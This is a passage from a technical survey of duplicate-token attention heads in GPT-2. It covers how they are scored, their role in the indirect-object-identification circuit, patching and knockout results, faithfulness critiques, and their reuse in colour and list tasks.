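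Names can also mislead, because papers label the same measurement differently. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) defines an "induction score" as attention to the previous occurrence of the current token, which is the duplicate score. The paper acknowledges this and notes that the scores are low even though the model is doing an induction task. Only 2–6% of heads pass the criterion. Switching to the usual induction target leaves the label unchanged for 86.9% of heads and changes it for the other 13.1%. Since that is more than the 2–6% that originally passed, many of the changes are presumably induction heads that the duplicate criterion had missed.

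*Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) calls the same measurement an "anti-induction" score. It describes anti-induction as finding the earlier copy and retrieving information that helps predict the token to its *left*. But the score only measures attention from a token to its earlier copy, so a duplicate-token head would score high whatever it retrieved. Olsson and colleagues use "anti-induction" for a different kind of head.

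All these scores measure where a head attends, not what it writes. Induction heads have a standard second test, the copying test, which checks whether the head's output on the repeated text points towards the token that actually comes next. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 pass it, but Wang and colleagues found that most of the heads that promote names in the IOI task do too. A head therefore has to pass both the attention test and the copying test to count as an induction head. Duplicate-token heads have no agreed second test, because researchers don't agree on what these heads write.

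#### Where to draw the line

Classifying heads by score requires a threshold. Xu divides a head's attention to its targets by $1/(T-k)$, where $T$ is the length of the text and $k$ is the number of targets, and assigns the head to a class if the ratio is at least 30. Xu counts an induction head as part of a circuit only if its ratio is at least 50, and a previous-token head only if its ratio is at least 100.

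A fixed ratio corresponds to very different amounts of attention in texts of different lengths. With one target, a ratio of 30 means 61% of a head's attention in a text of 50 tokens, 12% in a text of 256 and 3% in a text of 1,024. A duplicate-token head with a full self-match could never reach a ratio of 30 in the 50-token text.

The formula also can't be exactly what Xu's code computes. Attention never exceeds 1, so the ratio can't exceed $T-k$, yet Xu reports values of a million to ten million for some previous-token heads. The code may instead divide by the head's actual average attention to the other positions, which can be close to zero. A head would then get an enormous score just for putting almost no attention on those positions, and the cut-offs of 30, 50 and 100 would not mean what they do under the formula.

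*Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* also measures how concentrated the behaviour is within a layer, by dividing the summed scores of the top few heads by the layer's total. This measure needs no minimum score, but it still requires choosing how many heads to count, and a layer in which every head scores close to zero could look concentrated by chance.

### Shuffled tokens and repeated names

*Weights Read and Write Features* uses a more varied set of prompts. The paper scores components of the weight matrices instead of attention patterns. For each prompt it sorts the tokens into a set $P$, where a component of the right kind should be active, and a set $N$, where it should not. The score is

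$$\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{t \in P} \lvert e_t \rvert \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{t \in N} \lvert e_t \rvert,$$

where $e_t$ is the component's contribution at token $t$, or zero if its gate is closed. Three of the prompts have the same basic design, with first occurrences in $N$ followed by repeats in $P$. The paper runs four versions of each.

| Prompt | First part ($N$) | Second part ($P$) | Intended target |
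|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated | 60 random tokens | The same tokens in the same order | Induction |
| Shuffled | 60 random tokens | The same tokens in random order | Repeated tokens |
| Names | 12 first names | 120 names drawn from the same 12 | Repeated names |

Every token in the second part of the repeated prompt is a duplicate, so a component that detects duplicates will also pass the induction test. The shuffled prompt removes the fixed distance between each token and its earlier copy. In A B C D followed by B A D C, for example, the earlier copies are 3, 5, 3 and 5 places back, so a head that always attended four places back would miss them all. In a random shuffle of 60 tokens, about one token on average keeps its original position, so a head that always attended 60 places back would have a duplicate score of around 0.02.

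Shuffling still leaves the induction head's target in place. At the second B, an induction head can attend to C, the token that followed B the first time. Its prediction is wrong, because the next token is A, but its attention pattern is intact. So although the shuffled prompt can separate matching by content from matching by distance, it can't separate a duplicate-token head from an induction head unless the researcher also compares attention to the two targets or checks the predictions. Weight components have the same problem, since an induction component might be active throughout the shuffled half.

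The name prompt addresses the weakness that head 0.10 exposed by testing whether a component responds to repeated names, the words that matter for the IOI task. It repeats each name about ten times, so a component that responds only to a second mention might score badly.

In all three prompts, the repeats come later than the first occurrences. A component that became more active further into a text would therefore get a positive score even if it didn't detect repeats. A control text of 120 different tokens, scored in the same two halves, would show how much of the score is due to position.

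A further pair of prompts partly solves this. One interleaves first names with common nouns, and the other consists of six short hand-written passages in which one name and one noun each recur. The measure is a difference between two differences:

$$\Delta = (\text{repeated name} - \text{first name}) - (\text{repeated noun} - \text{first noun}),$$

where each term is the component's average activity on tokens of that kind. Drift over the length of the text should raise both brackets by similar amounts and so largely cancel out. A component that responds to all names equally gets about zero, as does one that responds equally to repeats of any word. The paper used this measure on two components that feed on the output of head 3.0. Component 101V of head 8.6 scored high on both prompts, and 2861V scored high only on the natural passages. If the paper had used only the artificial list, it would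 have missed the second one.

### Heads on ordinary text

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) present a tool for browsing the texts on which a head attends most strongly. They apply it to several heads of Claude Haiku 3.5 and conclude that a head's behaviour across a broad range of text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests.

One of their heads, which earlier work had studied for its part in measuring line width, attends from each line break to a previous one. This is duplicate-token attention, but for one particular token. On broad text, the head also attends from the second piece of a split word to the first, as from "ability" to "interpret", and from the last three digits of a year to the "1" before them. A test on line breaks would make it look like a duplicate-token head and miss the other two behaviours, while a test on random tokens would probably miss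 the line-break behaviour. Even the description of the year behaviour was too broad, because when the researchers tried one year after another, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986.

A second head attended to the correct answer in multiple-choice questions, which made it look specialized for them, but none of the texts that activated it most strongly contained such a question. Luger and colleagues think it may have one general function, finding content that the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat, but they aren't sure.

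Their study of induction heads shows a different limit. The induction score they compute on ordinary text picks out heads that copy literally, but it doesn't track heads that match more loosely. One such head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" because the two words share a vowel sound. It works like an induction head but matches rhymes instead of identical tokens, so a score that counts only identical tokens leaves out these matches.

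A narrow test can also give a cleaner result than ordinary text supports. Another head attends from a country to a city that doesn't belong to it. In 185 constructed sentences that listed four cities of a country and one foreign city, the head attended from the country's name to the foreign city more than to any of the others 98% of the time. On ordinary text, the researchers found the pattern hard to recognise. In one passage about Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a" with a weight of 0.87. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. An earlier head had written information about Zambia at the "a", and the later head was responding to that information rather than to the word.

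The same thing could happen with duplicate-token heads beyond the first layer. If an earlier head has copied "John" to another position, a later head might attend to that position as if it were an earlier "John", and every score would count the attention as a miss. These scores compare tokens, so they are most reliable in the earliest layers, where a position still mostly contains information about its own token. Most of GPT-2 small's duplicate-token heads are in those layers.

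The case studies can't show how often narrow tests mislead, because the researchers chose heads that looked interesting and worked mainly on one model. They also examined one pair of tokens at a time, which they note would miss a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, and otherwise to B". Duplicate-token heads follow such a rule when they attend to the current token or the start marker in the absence of an earlier copy. The first half of the random-token test could be used to detect this default, because no tokens repeat there, but the three standard scores use only the second half.

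## What does duplicate detection do when GPT-2 small picks the right name?

GPT-2 small uses duplicate detection to rule out a name. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the repeated name, "John", is the wrong answer, and the heads that detect the repetition make later heads attend less to it. These detection heads mostly provide information about where the repeated name first appeared, and very little about which name it is.

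Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on 100,000 sentences made from 15 templates, with 100 English first names and a short list of places and objects. The model preferred the right name to the repeated one in 99.3% of the sentences. The average logit difference was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the repeated one. A model could solve the task by listing the names, removing any that occur twice, and giving the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claim that a circuit of attention heads implements this procedure.

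### From the second "John" to the answer

In their notation, S1 and S2 are the first and second mentions of the repeated name (the subject), and IO is the right answer (the indirect object). The circuit has seven classes of heads.

| Class | Heads | Current token | Main target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | The token after S1 | S1 |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 3.0, 0.10 | S2 | S1 |
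| Induction | 5.5, 6.9, 5.8, 5.9 | S2 | The token after S1 |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Last token | S2 |
| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Last token | IO |
| Negative name-mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Last token | IO |
| Backup name-mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Last token | Varies |

These 26 heads and the measurements below come from the first version of the paper (November 2022). In the version published in 2023, Wang and colleagues count 28 heads, still in seven classes.

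The signal takes four steps to reach the output.

1. At the second "John", heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend to the first "John" and write to the residual stream. Induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 write to the same stream after attending to "went", the token after the first "John".
2. At the last token, "to", the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51, and copy information from its stream.
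3. Their output enters the queries of the name-mover heads and lowers those heads' attention to "John".
4. The name-movers attend mostly to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, and raise the logit of "Mary".

The second step is V-composition. The S-inhibition heads don't attend to the first "John" but still pass on information about its position, so other heads must already have brought that information to the second "John".

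Name-movers copy whatever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name, multiplied it by a name-mover's OV matrix and converted the result to logits. The name was among the top five tokens in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The answer therefore depends on how the name-movers divide their attention, and here repetition would normally favour the wrong name. Suppose, as an invented example, that a name-mover gives "Mary" and both mentions of "John" the same score and ignores all other tokens. "John" then gets two thirds of the attention. If the S-inhibition heads lower the score of both Johns by 3, "Mary" gets

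$$\frac{1}{1 + 2e^{-3}} \approx 0.91.$$

To test the third step, the researchers patched the path from all four S-inhibition heads to the name-movers' queries, using activations from sentences with three different names. The name-movers then attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

The same signal can have the opposite effect in other tasks. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports that in a task about coloured objects, duplication helps later heads find the token they should copy.

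### Position or name?

The output of an S-inhibition head could make the name-movers attend less to "John" in two ways. It could contain the name, so that they attend less to "John" wherever it occurs. Wang and colleagues call this the token signal. It could also contain the position of the first "John", so that they attend less to that position whatever name is there. They call this the position signal.

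To separate the two signals, the researchers ran the model on an altered sentence and stored the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads. They then inserted these outputs into a run on the original sentence and let the later layers recompute. For instance, in the altered sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the repeated name is still "John", but its first mention is where "Mary" stands in the original. The token signal therefore stays the same, while the position signal points to "Mary" instead of "John".

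The table shows all six combinations, with shortened example sentences. The logit difference is always for the original sentence, so a negative value means the model gives "John" a higher logit than "Mary".

| Source of the S-inhibition outputs | Position signal | Token signal | Logit difference | Formula below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John …, John gave | Original | Original | 3.55 | 3.30 |
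| Anna and Paul …, Paul gave | Original | Unrelated | 2.45 | 2.31 |
| John and Mary …, Mary gave | Original | Inverted | 1.77 | 1.32 |
| John and Mary …, John gave | Inverted | Original | −0.99 | −1.32 |
| Paul and Anna …, Paul gave | Inverted | Unrelated | −1.96 | −2.31 |
| Mary and John …, Mary gave | Inverted | Inverted | −3.16 | −3.30 |

Inverting the position signal alone gives the wrong name a higher logit than the right one. Inverting only the token signal halves the logit difference but leaves the right name ahead. With both inverted, "John" leads by almost as much as "Mary" originally did, and the name-mover heads attend to the first "John" and copy it.

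Wang and colleagues summarise the results as

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\, S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, S_{\text{tok}},$$

where $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, unrelated or inverted token signal. They give the average error as 7% of the baseline. The two signals do seem to add up, since inverting the position lowers the logit difference by between 4.4 and 4.9 whatever the token signal is.

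However, the measured value is above the formula's prediction in all six cases, by 0.28 on average. Adding a constant of 0.28 to the formula would cut the average error to about 0.10. This constant could represent a slight preference for the right name that does not pass through the four S-inhibition heads. That preference would be small compared with the two signals, which suggests that these heads carry almost all the information that separates the two names.

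*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, later used this decomposition as a test. Each method has to locate the position and token signals as variables in GPT-2 small. The score is the squared error between the logits predicted by a simple causal model of the task and those GPT-2 small gives after the intervention.

### Which heads supply the position signal?

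Wang and colleagues then repeated the exchange one step earlier in the circuit, replacing the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads at the second "John". Outputs from sentences with altered positions reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads had. Using outputs from sentences with a different repeated name in the same positions had less than 8% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads.

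So the duplicate-token and induction heads together supply most of the position signal and very little of the token signal. An obvious alternative source for the token signal is the second "John", whose residual stream contains the name from the start. The S-inhibition heads attend to it and can copy the name without help from a duplicate-token head. This part of the mechanism doesn't need duplicate detection. It would work just as well if the name-movers avoided whatever name the S-inhibition heads attend to, because in these sentences that name is always the wrong answer. By the formula, the token signal accounts for about 0.99 of the logit difference.

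#### What kind of position?

Wang and colleagues also replaced the S-inhibition outputs with those from sentences with a longer prefix. The longer prefix moves both mentions of the repeated name later in the text but keeps the distance between them constant. The logit difference was 3.56 before the exchange and 3.57 after it. An absolute position in the signal would have pointed the name-movers to the wrong place, so this is good evidence that the signal doesn't contain one.

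They expect the signal to be mostly the relative position of the two mentions, for example "six tokens back". The prefix test can't confirm this, because a longer prefix also preserves the order of the names and the words around them. The six-dataset experiment can't confirm it either, because swapping "Mary" and "John" changes both the distance, by two tokens, and which name follows "and". Kissane and colleagues later varied the distance in experiments on layers 5 and 6, and this had little effect as long as the repeated name stayed on the same side of "and".

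The circuit's structure gives another reason to doubt that the signal is purely a distance. A name-mover forms its query at the last token and compares it with a key at the first "John". A distance counted back from the *second* "John" would not match anything in that key unless some component also converted it to a position that the key contains. A label such as "the name after 'and'" needs no conversion, because an early previous-token head can write it into the residual stream at the first "John", where the name-mover's key can include it. This explanation would fit the results well, but it is a conjecture, because none of these experiments directly examined the name-movers' keys.

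### Removing the duplicate-token heads

Wang and colleagues ran their knockouts on the circuit alone, which has a logit difference of about 3.10. They removed all three duplicate-token heads, counting the "fuzzy" head 0.10 as one, and also removed each pair of them.

| Duplicate-token heads left in the circuit | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.10 and 3.0 | 3.10 |
| Only 0.1 | 1.90 |
| Only 0.10 | 1.66 |
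| Only 3.0 | 1.05 |
| None | 0.60 |

Without any of them, the right name is less than twice as probable as the repeated one, compared with about 22 times as probable in the intact circuit.

Putting back head 0.1 alone adds 1.30, 0.10 alone adds 1.06 and 3.0 alone adds 0.45. Head 3.0 contributes the least, although evidence from weights and sparse autoencoders points to it as the clearest source of a repeat signal. One likely reason is that a knockout measures everything a head affects, and the two first-layer heads can also act through 3.0, the induction heads and the MLPs. Head 0.10 adds more than 3.0 despite failing the random-token test.

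Removing the four induction heads leaves a logit difference of 0.97. The duplicate-token and induction heads therefore don't act as backups for each other, since removing either group eliminates most of the circuit's logit difference of 3.10. The losses, 2.50 without the duplicate-token heads and 2.13 without the induction heads, add up to more than that total. Perhaps the S-inhibition or name-mover heads respond only weakly when one group's signal is missing.

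The figure of 0.60 is also lower than one might expect. If removing the duplicate-token heads only weakened the position signal, the token signal should still contribute about 0.99, or somewhat less in the circuit, which is weaker than the full model. The difference is small, and no one has tested the formula with the position signal missing rather than inverted. But the low figure would make sense if these heads also affected how much the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", and there is some evidence that they do.

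#### The effect through the keys

The values of the S-inhibition heads at the second "John" determine what information the heads copy from that token. The keys there help determine how much the heads attend to the token, and so how much of that information they copy. Wang and colleagues patched paths into both the values and the keys. Several paths into the keys had significant effects, though the values mattered more. Paths into the queries had no significant effect.

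Through the keys, heads 0.1 and 3.0 make the model slightly worse at choosing the right name, the opposite of their effect through the values. (The appendix sentence reporting this refers to values, but the experiment and its plot are about keys, so this is presumably a slip.) Wang and colleagues do not explain the reversal. The simplest explanation is that what these two heads write at the second "John" makes the S-inhibition heads attend to that token a little less. The net effect of the two heads is still strongly positive, because without them the S-inhibition heads would have much less position information to copy.

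Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 help through the keys of the S-inhibition heads. The induction heads, 5.8 and 5.9, have less clear-cut attention patterns than 5.5 and 6.9, and 5.8 gives the token after the first "John" less than 0.1 of its attention. Wang and colleagues suggest that all three heads amplify the position signal that the other heads write. On this account, head 0.10 adds little information about the first "John", but makes the S-inhibition heads attend more to the position that holds that information.

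#### The average that hid the effect

The knockout result depends heavily on which average replaces the heads' output. In an earlier version, the researchers averaged over sentences that contained a repeated name, and removing the duplicate-token and induction heads seemed to have little effect. That average removed the information about which name was repeated but kept the information that a name was repeated, so the researchers switched to sentences with three different names. The small effect in the earlier version agrees with the patching result of under 8%, because these heads contribute very little information about which name was repeated.

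Even the improved average keeps some relevant information. It is taken over sentences with the same template, so the word before each name is the same in all of them, and so is the output of a head that records that a name follows "and". Replacing such a head with its average would leave that information in place, so the knockouts can't show which heads supply it to the duplicate-token heads.

### When both names occur twice

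If the model removed every repeated name, it should have no basis for choosing between two names that both occur twice. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a short sentence that repeats the right name, such as "Mary had a good day", between the sentence that introduces both people and the one in which John gives something away. As a control, they used the same texts with "John" in the added sentence, which kept the length the same without repeating "Mary".

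| Text | Logit difference | Probability of the right name | Wrong name preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.55 | 0.49 | 0.7% |
| Extra "John" | 3.64 | 0.59 | 0.4% |
| Extra "Mary" | 1.23 | 0.36 | 23.4% |

Repeating the right name clearly makes the model less accurate, and the control shows that the extra sentence alone doesn't cause the drop. Wang and colleagues call these texts adversarial examples and say that knowing the circuit helped them find them, though they admit that someone could have found them without it. The result is also evidence against the simple procedure, because the model still ranks the right name above the wrong one in more than three quarters of cases.

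The circuit suggests an explanation that the procedure leaves out. When a duplicate-token head detects the second "Mary", it writes only to that token's residual stream. The name-movers don't receive this information unless the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" and copy it. In these texts, the S-inhibition heads attend to both the second "Mary" and the second "John".

The formula gives a rough idea of the balance. Suppose a fraction $\alpha$ of what the S-inhibition heads copy comes from the second "John" and the rest from the second "Mary", where both signals point the other way. If the two sources simply average out, the logit difference should be

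$$3.30\,\alpha - 3.30\,(1 - \alpha) = 3.30\,(2\alpha - 1).$$

The measured value of 1.23 corresponds to an $\alpha$ of about 0.69, so about a third of the signal would come from "Mary". This is an estimate, since Wang and colleagues fitted the formula to shorter texts and never tested such mixtures.

A later experiment put the repeated name in a place name instead, as in "Later, John and Mary went to Mary Park. John gave a drink to". The control replaced "Mary Park" with a name such as "Cedar Park". Across 128 matched pairs of texts, built from eight templates and 16 pairs of names, the logit difference was on average only 0.23 lower than in the control. The right name had the higher logit in 94.5% of the texts, compared with 95.4% in the control.

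At the second "Mary", the duplicate-token heads put a little over half of their attention on the first one, compared with almost none in the control. This is about as much as they do for a repeated subject, so they don't explain the small effect. Most of the S-inhibition heads' attention, however, stayed on the second "John". This suggests that detecting a duplicate makes the model avoid it only if the S-inhibition heads read the token where the duplicate-token heads wrote their result.

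Attention may not be the whole explanation. By the same rough formula, a drop of 0.23 means only about 3% of the signal came from "Mary", yet two of the S-inhibition heads shifted a noticeable share of their attention to it. The repeat signal at "Mary" in a place name may differ from the one at a person's name, for example because the first mention is only three tokens back. The experiment was small and informal, and it didn't patch any activations, so it can't separate these two explanations. But it fits well with the V-composition account, under which the two tests should give different results if the S-inhibition heads attend more to a "Mary" who is the subject of a sentence than to one in the name of a park.

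### How faithful is the circuit?

Replacing the output of every attention head outside the circuit with its average leaves GPT-2 small with 87% of its logit difference, a measure that Wang and colleagues call faithfulness. Several results suggest that this figure does not show that the circuit is nearly complete.

A circuit with 13 heads is about as faithful as the one with 26, so faithfulness can't show which one is right. The smaller circuit has the three name-movers, the four S-inhibition heads, and two heads each from the induction, duplicate-token and previous-token classes. Wang and colleagues therefore ran another test, in which they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the two logit differences. When they removed a whole class at a time, the two stayed close, so the rest of GPT-2 small did not make up for the missing duplicate-token heads. But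 when they searched for less obvious combinations, they found sets of heads whose removal made the circuit and the model differ by up to 3.09, almost the entire original logit difference. One such set includes head 3.0, a name-mover, both negative name-movers, a backup name-mover, an induction head and a previous-token head. The researchers couldn't interpret these sets.

The tests also leave every MLP intact. Knocking out the first-layer MLP alone reverses the sign of the logit difference, and knocking out all the other MLPs together brings it to −1.1. The circuit describes how information about the names moves between tokens, but it doesn't explain how the MLPs transform that information.

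Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, remeasured the same circuit with small changes to the method. One change was to knock out connections instead of whole heads, so that each replacement affects only one later component. Wang and colleagues describe their circuit in terms of connections but tested it by replacing heads. When Miller and colleagues knocked out all the connections outside the circuit and kept Wang and colleagues' distinction between token positions, the typical score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model does. This may be because the circuit leaves out connections that normally favour the repeated name.

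Replacing heads with their output on a single sentence with three names gave lower scores than replacing them with an average output. Averaging over more sentences raised the score, and ignoring token positions lowered it. The circuit also did better when the repeated name came first, as in "John and Mary …, John", than when it came second, but the experiments don't show why.

Scores also vary a lot between sentences, which the averages don't show. Miller and colleagues found that the middle half of the scores for single prompts could span as much as 50 percentage points, and a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Those extreme scores are less concerning than the spread in the middle half, because a score divides by the full model's logit difference and becomes enormous when that difference is close to zero. Even in the unmodified model, the logit difference has a standard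 deviation of around 40% of its average. The researchers who found the circuit have no good explanation for this, but they suspect that different templates use slightly different circuits.

These results weaken the claim that the 26 heads fully account for the task. They do less to weaken the claims about duplicate-token heads, which rest mainly on patching experiments that change particular signals and flip the model's answer. But Miller and colleagues' broader point that the replacement input partly determines which task the circuit has to perform applies to these claims too. Sentences with three different names remove the repetition but keep the grammar, so they work well for finding heads that detect a repeated name but poorly for finding heads that recognise that a name should come next.

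Automatic searches for circuits give similar results. Mueller and colleagues measured how far a circuit's faithfulness is from 100%, averaged over circuits that contain between 0.1% and all of the model's connections. On this task in GPT-2 small, several methods that select single connections scored 0.02 or 0.03, while methods that select whole heads and MLPs scored 0.27 or worse, and random circuits scored 0.75. A small set of connections can therefore reproduce the model's preference very closely, but an automatic search may not find the same mechanism as Wang and colleagues did.

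Wang and colleagues also list checks they did not have time to do. Some concern the QK and OV matrices of the duplicate-token heads, which later work has partly examined. They also did not confirm from the weights that the induction heads copy tokens and depend on the previous-token heads through K-composition, and they did not investigate how an induction head, which normally promotes the next token, supplies a position signal.

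The researchers also could not fully explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John". Effects through the keys account for only part of this attention. In texts with two repeated names, the duplicate-token heads detect both repeats, but which one affects the model's answer depends on where the S-inhibition heads attend.

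## Which other tasks use duplicate-token heads?

Besides IOI, researchers have traced duplicate-token heads in the tasks of naming an object's colour and continuing a sequence. To find the missing item in a list, GPT-2 small uses the S-inhibition heads, which in IOI read the output of duplicate-token heads. The effect of a repeated token depends on the task, because later heads determine whether the model avoids it or looks for something next to it.

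| Task | Model | What repeats | What later heads do |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | The wrong name | Avoid it |
| Object's colour | GPT-2 Medium | The object in the question | Look for its colour |
| Missing item | GPT-2 small | Every item except the answer | Avoid them |
| Sequence | GPT-2 small | Filler words such as "born in" | Unknown |

### Naming an object's colour

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, by Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick, tests GPT-2 Medium on texts that list three coloured objects and ask for the colour of one. For example, one text lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then asks for the colour of the pencil. A worked example at the start shows the model that it should answer with a colour. In 1,000 such texts, the model always answered with one of the three colours, but it was right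 only 49.6% of the time.

Path patching gave the following account. (Head numbers here refer to GPT-2 Medium and have nothing to do with the same numbers in GPT-2 small.)

1. At the second "pencil", duplicate-token heads such as 6.4 attend to the first "pencil", and induction heads such as 9.3 attend to the token after it.
2. At the end of the text, heads 11.6, 11.7 and 12.15 attend mainly to the second "pencil" and the word "color". The researchers call them content gatherers.
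3. The content gatherers' output enters the queries of the mover heads, which attend to the colour words and copy the one that gets the most attention.

In IOI, S-inhibition heads occupy the middle step, and the repetition steers the mover heads' attention away from certain tokens, whereas here it steers their attention toward them. Blocking the content gatherers' attention to the question reduced accuracy to 35%, about the same as guessing among three colours.
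Blocking the same attention in three random heads from those layers left accuracy at 49.9%.

The design of the patching also implies that the duplicate-token heads write something that depends on which object was repeated, such as its identity, its position or the words beside it. The question in the replacement texts was about a different object from the same list, so those texts contained a repeat too. A flag that marked only that an object was repeated would have been the same in the original and replacement texts, and swapping it would have changed nothing.

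The copied information could even be the colour. In "a blue pencil", the colour comes right before the object, so a previous-token head could write "blue" into the residual stream at the first "pencil", and a duplicate-token head could copy it to the second. An induction head is less suited to this because it attends to the comma after the first "pencil". The experiments don't test this possibility.

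#### How much do the two circuits share?

The researchers also traced the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Medium and kept the 2% most important heads for each task. The two circuits share 25 heads. Another four appear only in IOI (three S-inhibition heads and a negative mover) and three only in the colour task (the content gatherers), so 25 of the 32 heads (78%) are shared.

Two control tasks overlap much less with the colour circuit. It contains 4 of the 18 components that complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, and 4 of the 16 that name a country's capital. But each of these totals includes nine MLPs, whereas the 78% counts only attention heads. Counting only heads, the colour circuit contains 4 of 9 for the year task and 4 of 7 for the capitals task, against 25 of the 29 in the IOI circuit. IOI is still clearly the closest match, though by a smaller margin than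 in the published percentages. The heads that the control tasks share with the colour circuit are induction and mover heads, so they are not evidence that duplicate-token heads are involved in every task.

#### Forcing the S-inhibition heads to help

GPT-2 Medium's three S-inhibition heads, 12.3, 13.4 and 13.13, are active in the colour task but don't help. They spread their attention over all three colours and the answer to the worked example. In IOI the wrong answer is a repeated name, and these heads can use the repetition to identify it, but the colour task has no comparable signal for the wrong colours.

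The researchers forced the S-inhibition heads and the negative mover head 19.1 to divide their attention equally between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes. Accuracy reached 81.5% when they changed only the S-inhibition heads and 78.1% when they changed only the negative mover head. The mover heads also attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the IOI circuit.

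This is good evidence that S-inhibition heads can steer mover heads in a task without names. The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look, because the researchers used the right answer to choose which colours to suppress. Since the model always names one of the three colours, a head that lowers the logits of the two wrong ones is almost certain to help. The intervention also bypasses the duplicate-token heads, so it tests how later heads use a signal, not how the model detects a repeat.

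### The channel from head 3.0 to head 7.9

In *Talking Heads*, the same three researchers returned to GPT-2 small to find out how head 3.0 passes its signal to S-inhibition head 7.9. They first computed composition scores from the heads' full weight matrices, but heads known to interact often scored no higher than random pairs. So they split each OV matrix into 64 components by singular value decomposition:

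$$W_{OV} = \sum_{k=0}^{63} s_k\, u_k^{\top} v_k.$$

The row vectors $u_k$ and $v_k$ have length one. Component $k$ takes the dot product of the input with $u_k$, multiplies it by the component's strength $s_k$, and writes $v_k$ scaled by the result. Components are numbered from zero, strongest first, so 3.0.1 is the second-strongest component of head 3.0.

For a single component of each head, the composition score reduces to $\lvert v_k \cdot u'_l \rvert$, the overlap between the direction that the first one writes and the direction that the second one reads. The score for two full matrices satisfies

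$$\text{score}^2 = \frac{\sum_{k,l} s_k^2\, s_l'^2\, (v_k \cdot u'_l)^2}{\sum_{k,l} s_k^2\, s_l'^2},$$

which is a weighted average over 4,096 pairs of components. This explains why the full score is so uninformative. Suppose all components are equally strong and their directions are random, so that the typical overlap in 768 dimensions is about 0.036. Raising one pair's overlap to 0.5 would create an obvious connection between the heads, but the full score would only go from 0.0361 to 0.0369.

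When head 3.0 is split into 64 components, two of them, 3.0.1 and 3.0.2, overlap with component 7.9.6 far more than the other 62 do. These two directions also separated repeated tokens from new ones quite well on long texts of random tokens with some repeats inserted. Because the tokens were random, this supports the view that head 3.0 writes a general repetition signal rather than one specific to names.

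#### Editing the channel

The researchers tested the channel on 200 IOI sentences, half with each order of the names. They added vectors from the plane of 3.0.1 and 3.0.2 to the residual stream at the first mention of either name, just before the S-inhibition heads. They could control which of the two names head 9.9 attended to less by changing the vector's size and sign. Random heads and components outside the channel didn't have this effect.

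The S-inhibition heads therefore respond to this signal. But head 3.0 normally writes it at the *second* "John", so the edit puts the signal in an unusual place and doesn't show how much the model relies on it in an ordinary sentence. Deleting 3.0.1 and 3.0.2 from the weights would test this more directly, but the weight edits removed components from the S-inhibition heads instead. Deleting the best-connected component of one such head generally reduced head 9.9's preference for the right name by 7–14%, although deleting head 7.3's made little difference.

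The S-inhibition heads' own output is better described as a signal for which name to avoid than as a record of repetition. When the researchers replaced the output of head 8.10 with a multiple of one component's direction, the sign of the multiple determined whether head 9.9 avoided the first or second name, regardless of what the names were. Swapping the S-inhibition signal between closely matched sentences removed 97.5% of the logit difference on average, but only 35% of the answers switched to the other name.

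### Finding the missing item

*Talking Heads* also tests a task in which many tokens repeat. Each text lists several objects to buy, then mentions all but one of them again in a different order, and the model has to name the remaining object. An induction head can't solve this alone because the order has changed. The researchers wrote 250 texts for each list length from 3 to 20.

The S-inhibition heads attend to the repeated objects and suppress them, much as they do with the repeated name in IOI. A single component's direction was enough to select either of two names, but with longer lists it could move head 9.9's attention only to the first or last object. The researchers then varied three components together, apparently one each from heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. Each object then had its own region of this three-dimensional space, but at around nine or ten objects the regions became small and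 began to break up.

Setting the three components to a region that suited the right answer raised accuracy from 64% to 86% for three objects. For eight objects, accuracy reached about 51%, roughly the unmodified model's accuracy with four. As in the colour task, the researchers needed to know the answer to choose the setting. The channel can therefore select an object more accurately than it normally does in the model.

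This suggests that some of the model's errors arise after duplicate detection. Even if head 3.0 marks every repeated object correctly, the S-inhibition heads could still fail to turn those marks into one clear choice. However, the experiments didn't measure the duplicate-token heads on these lists, so those heads may also miss some repeats.

Even perfect duplicate detection would not be enough to single out one candidate when several repeat, as in the IOI texts where both names occur twice. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* found that heads 0.1 and 0.10 attend equally to the first mention of each name in such texts.

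### Continuing a sequence

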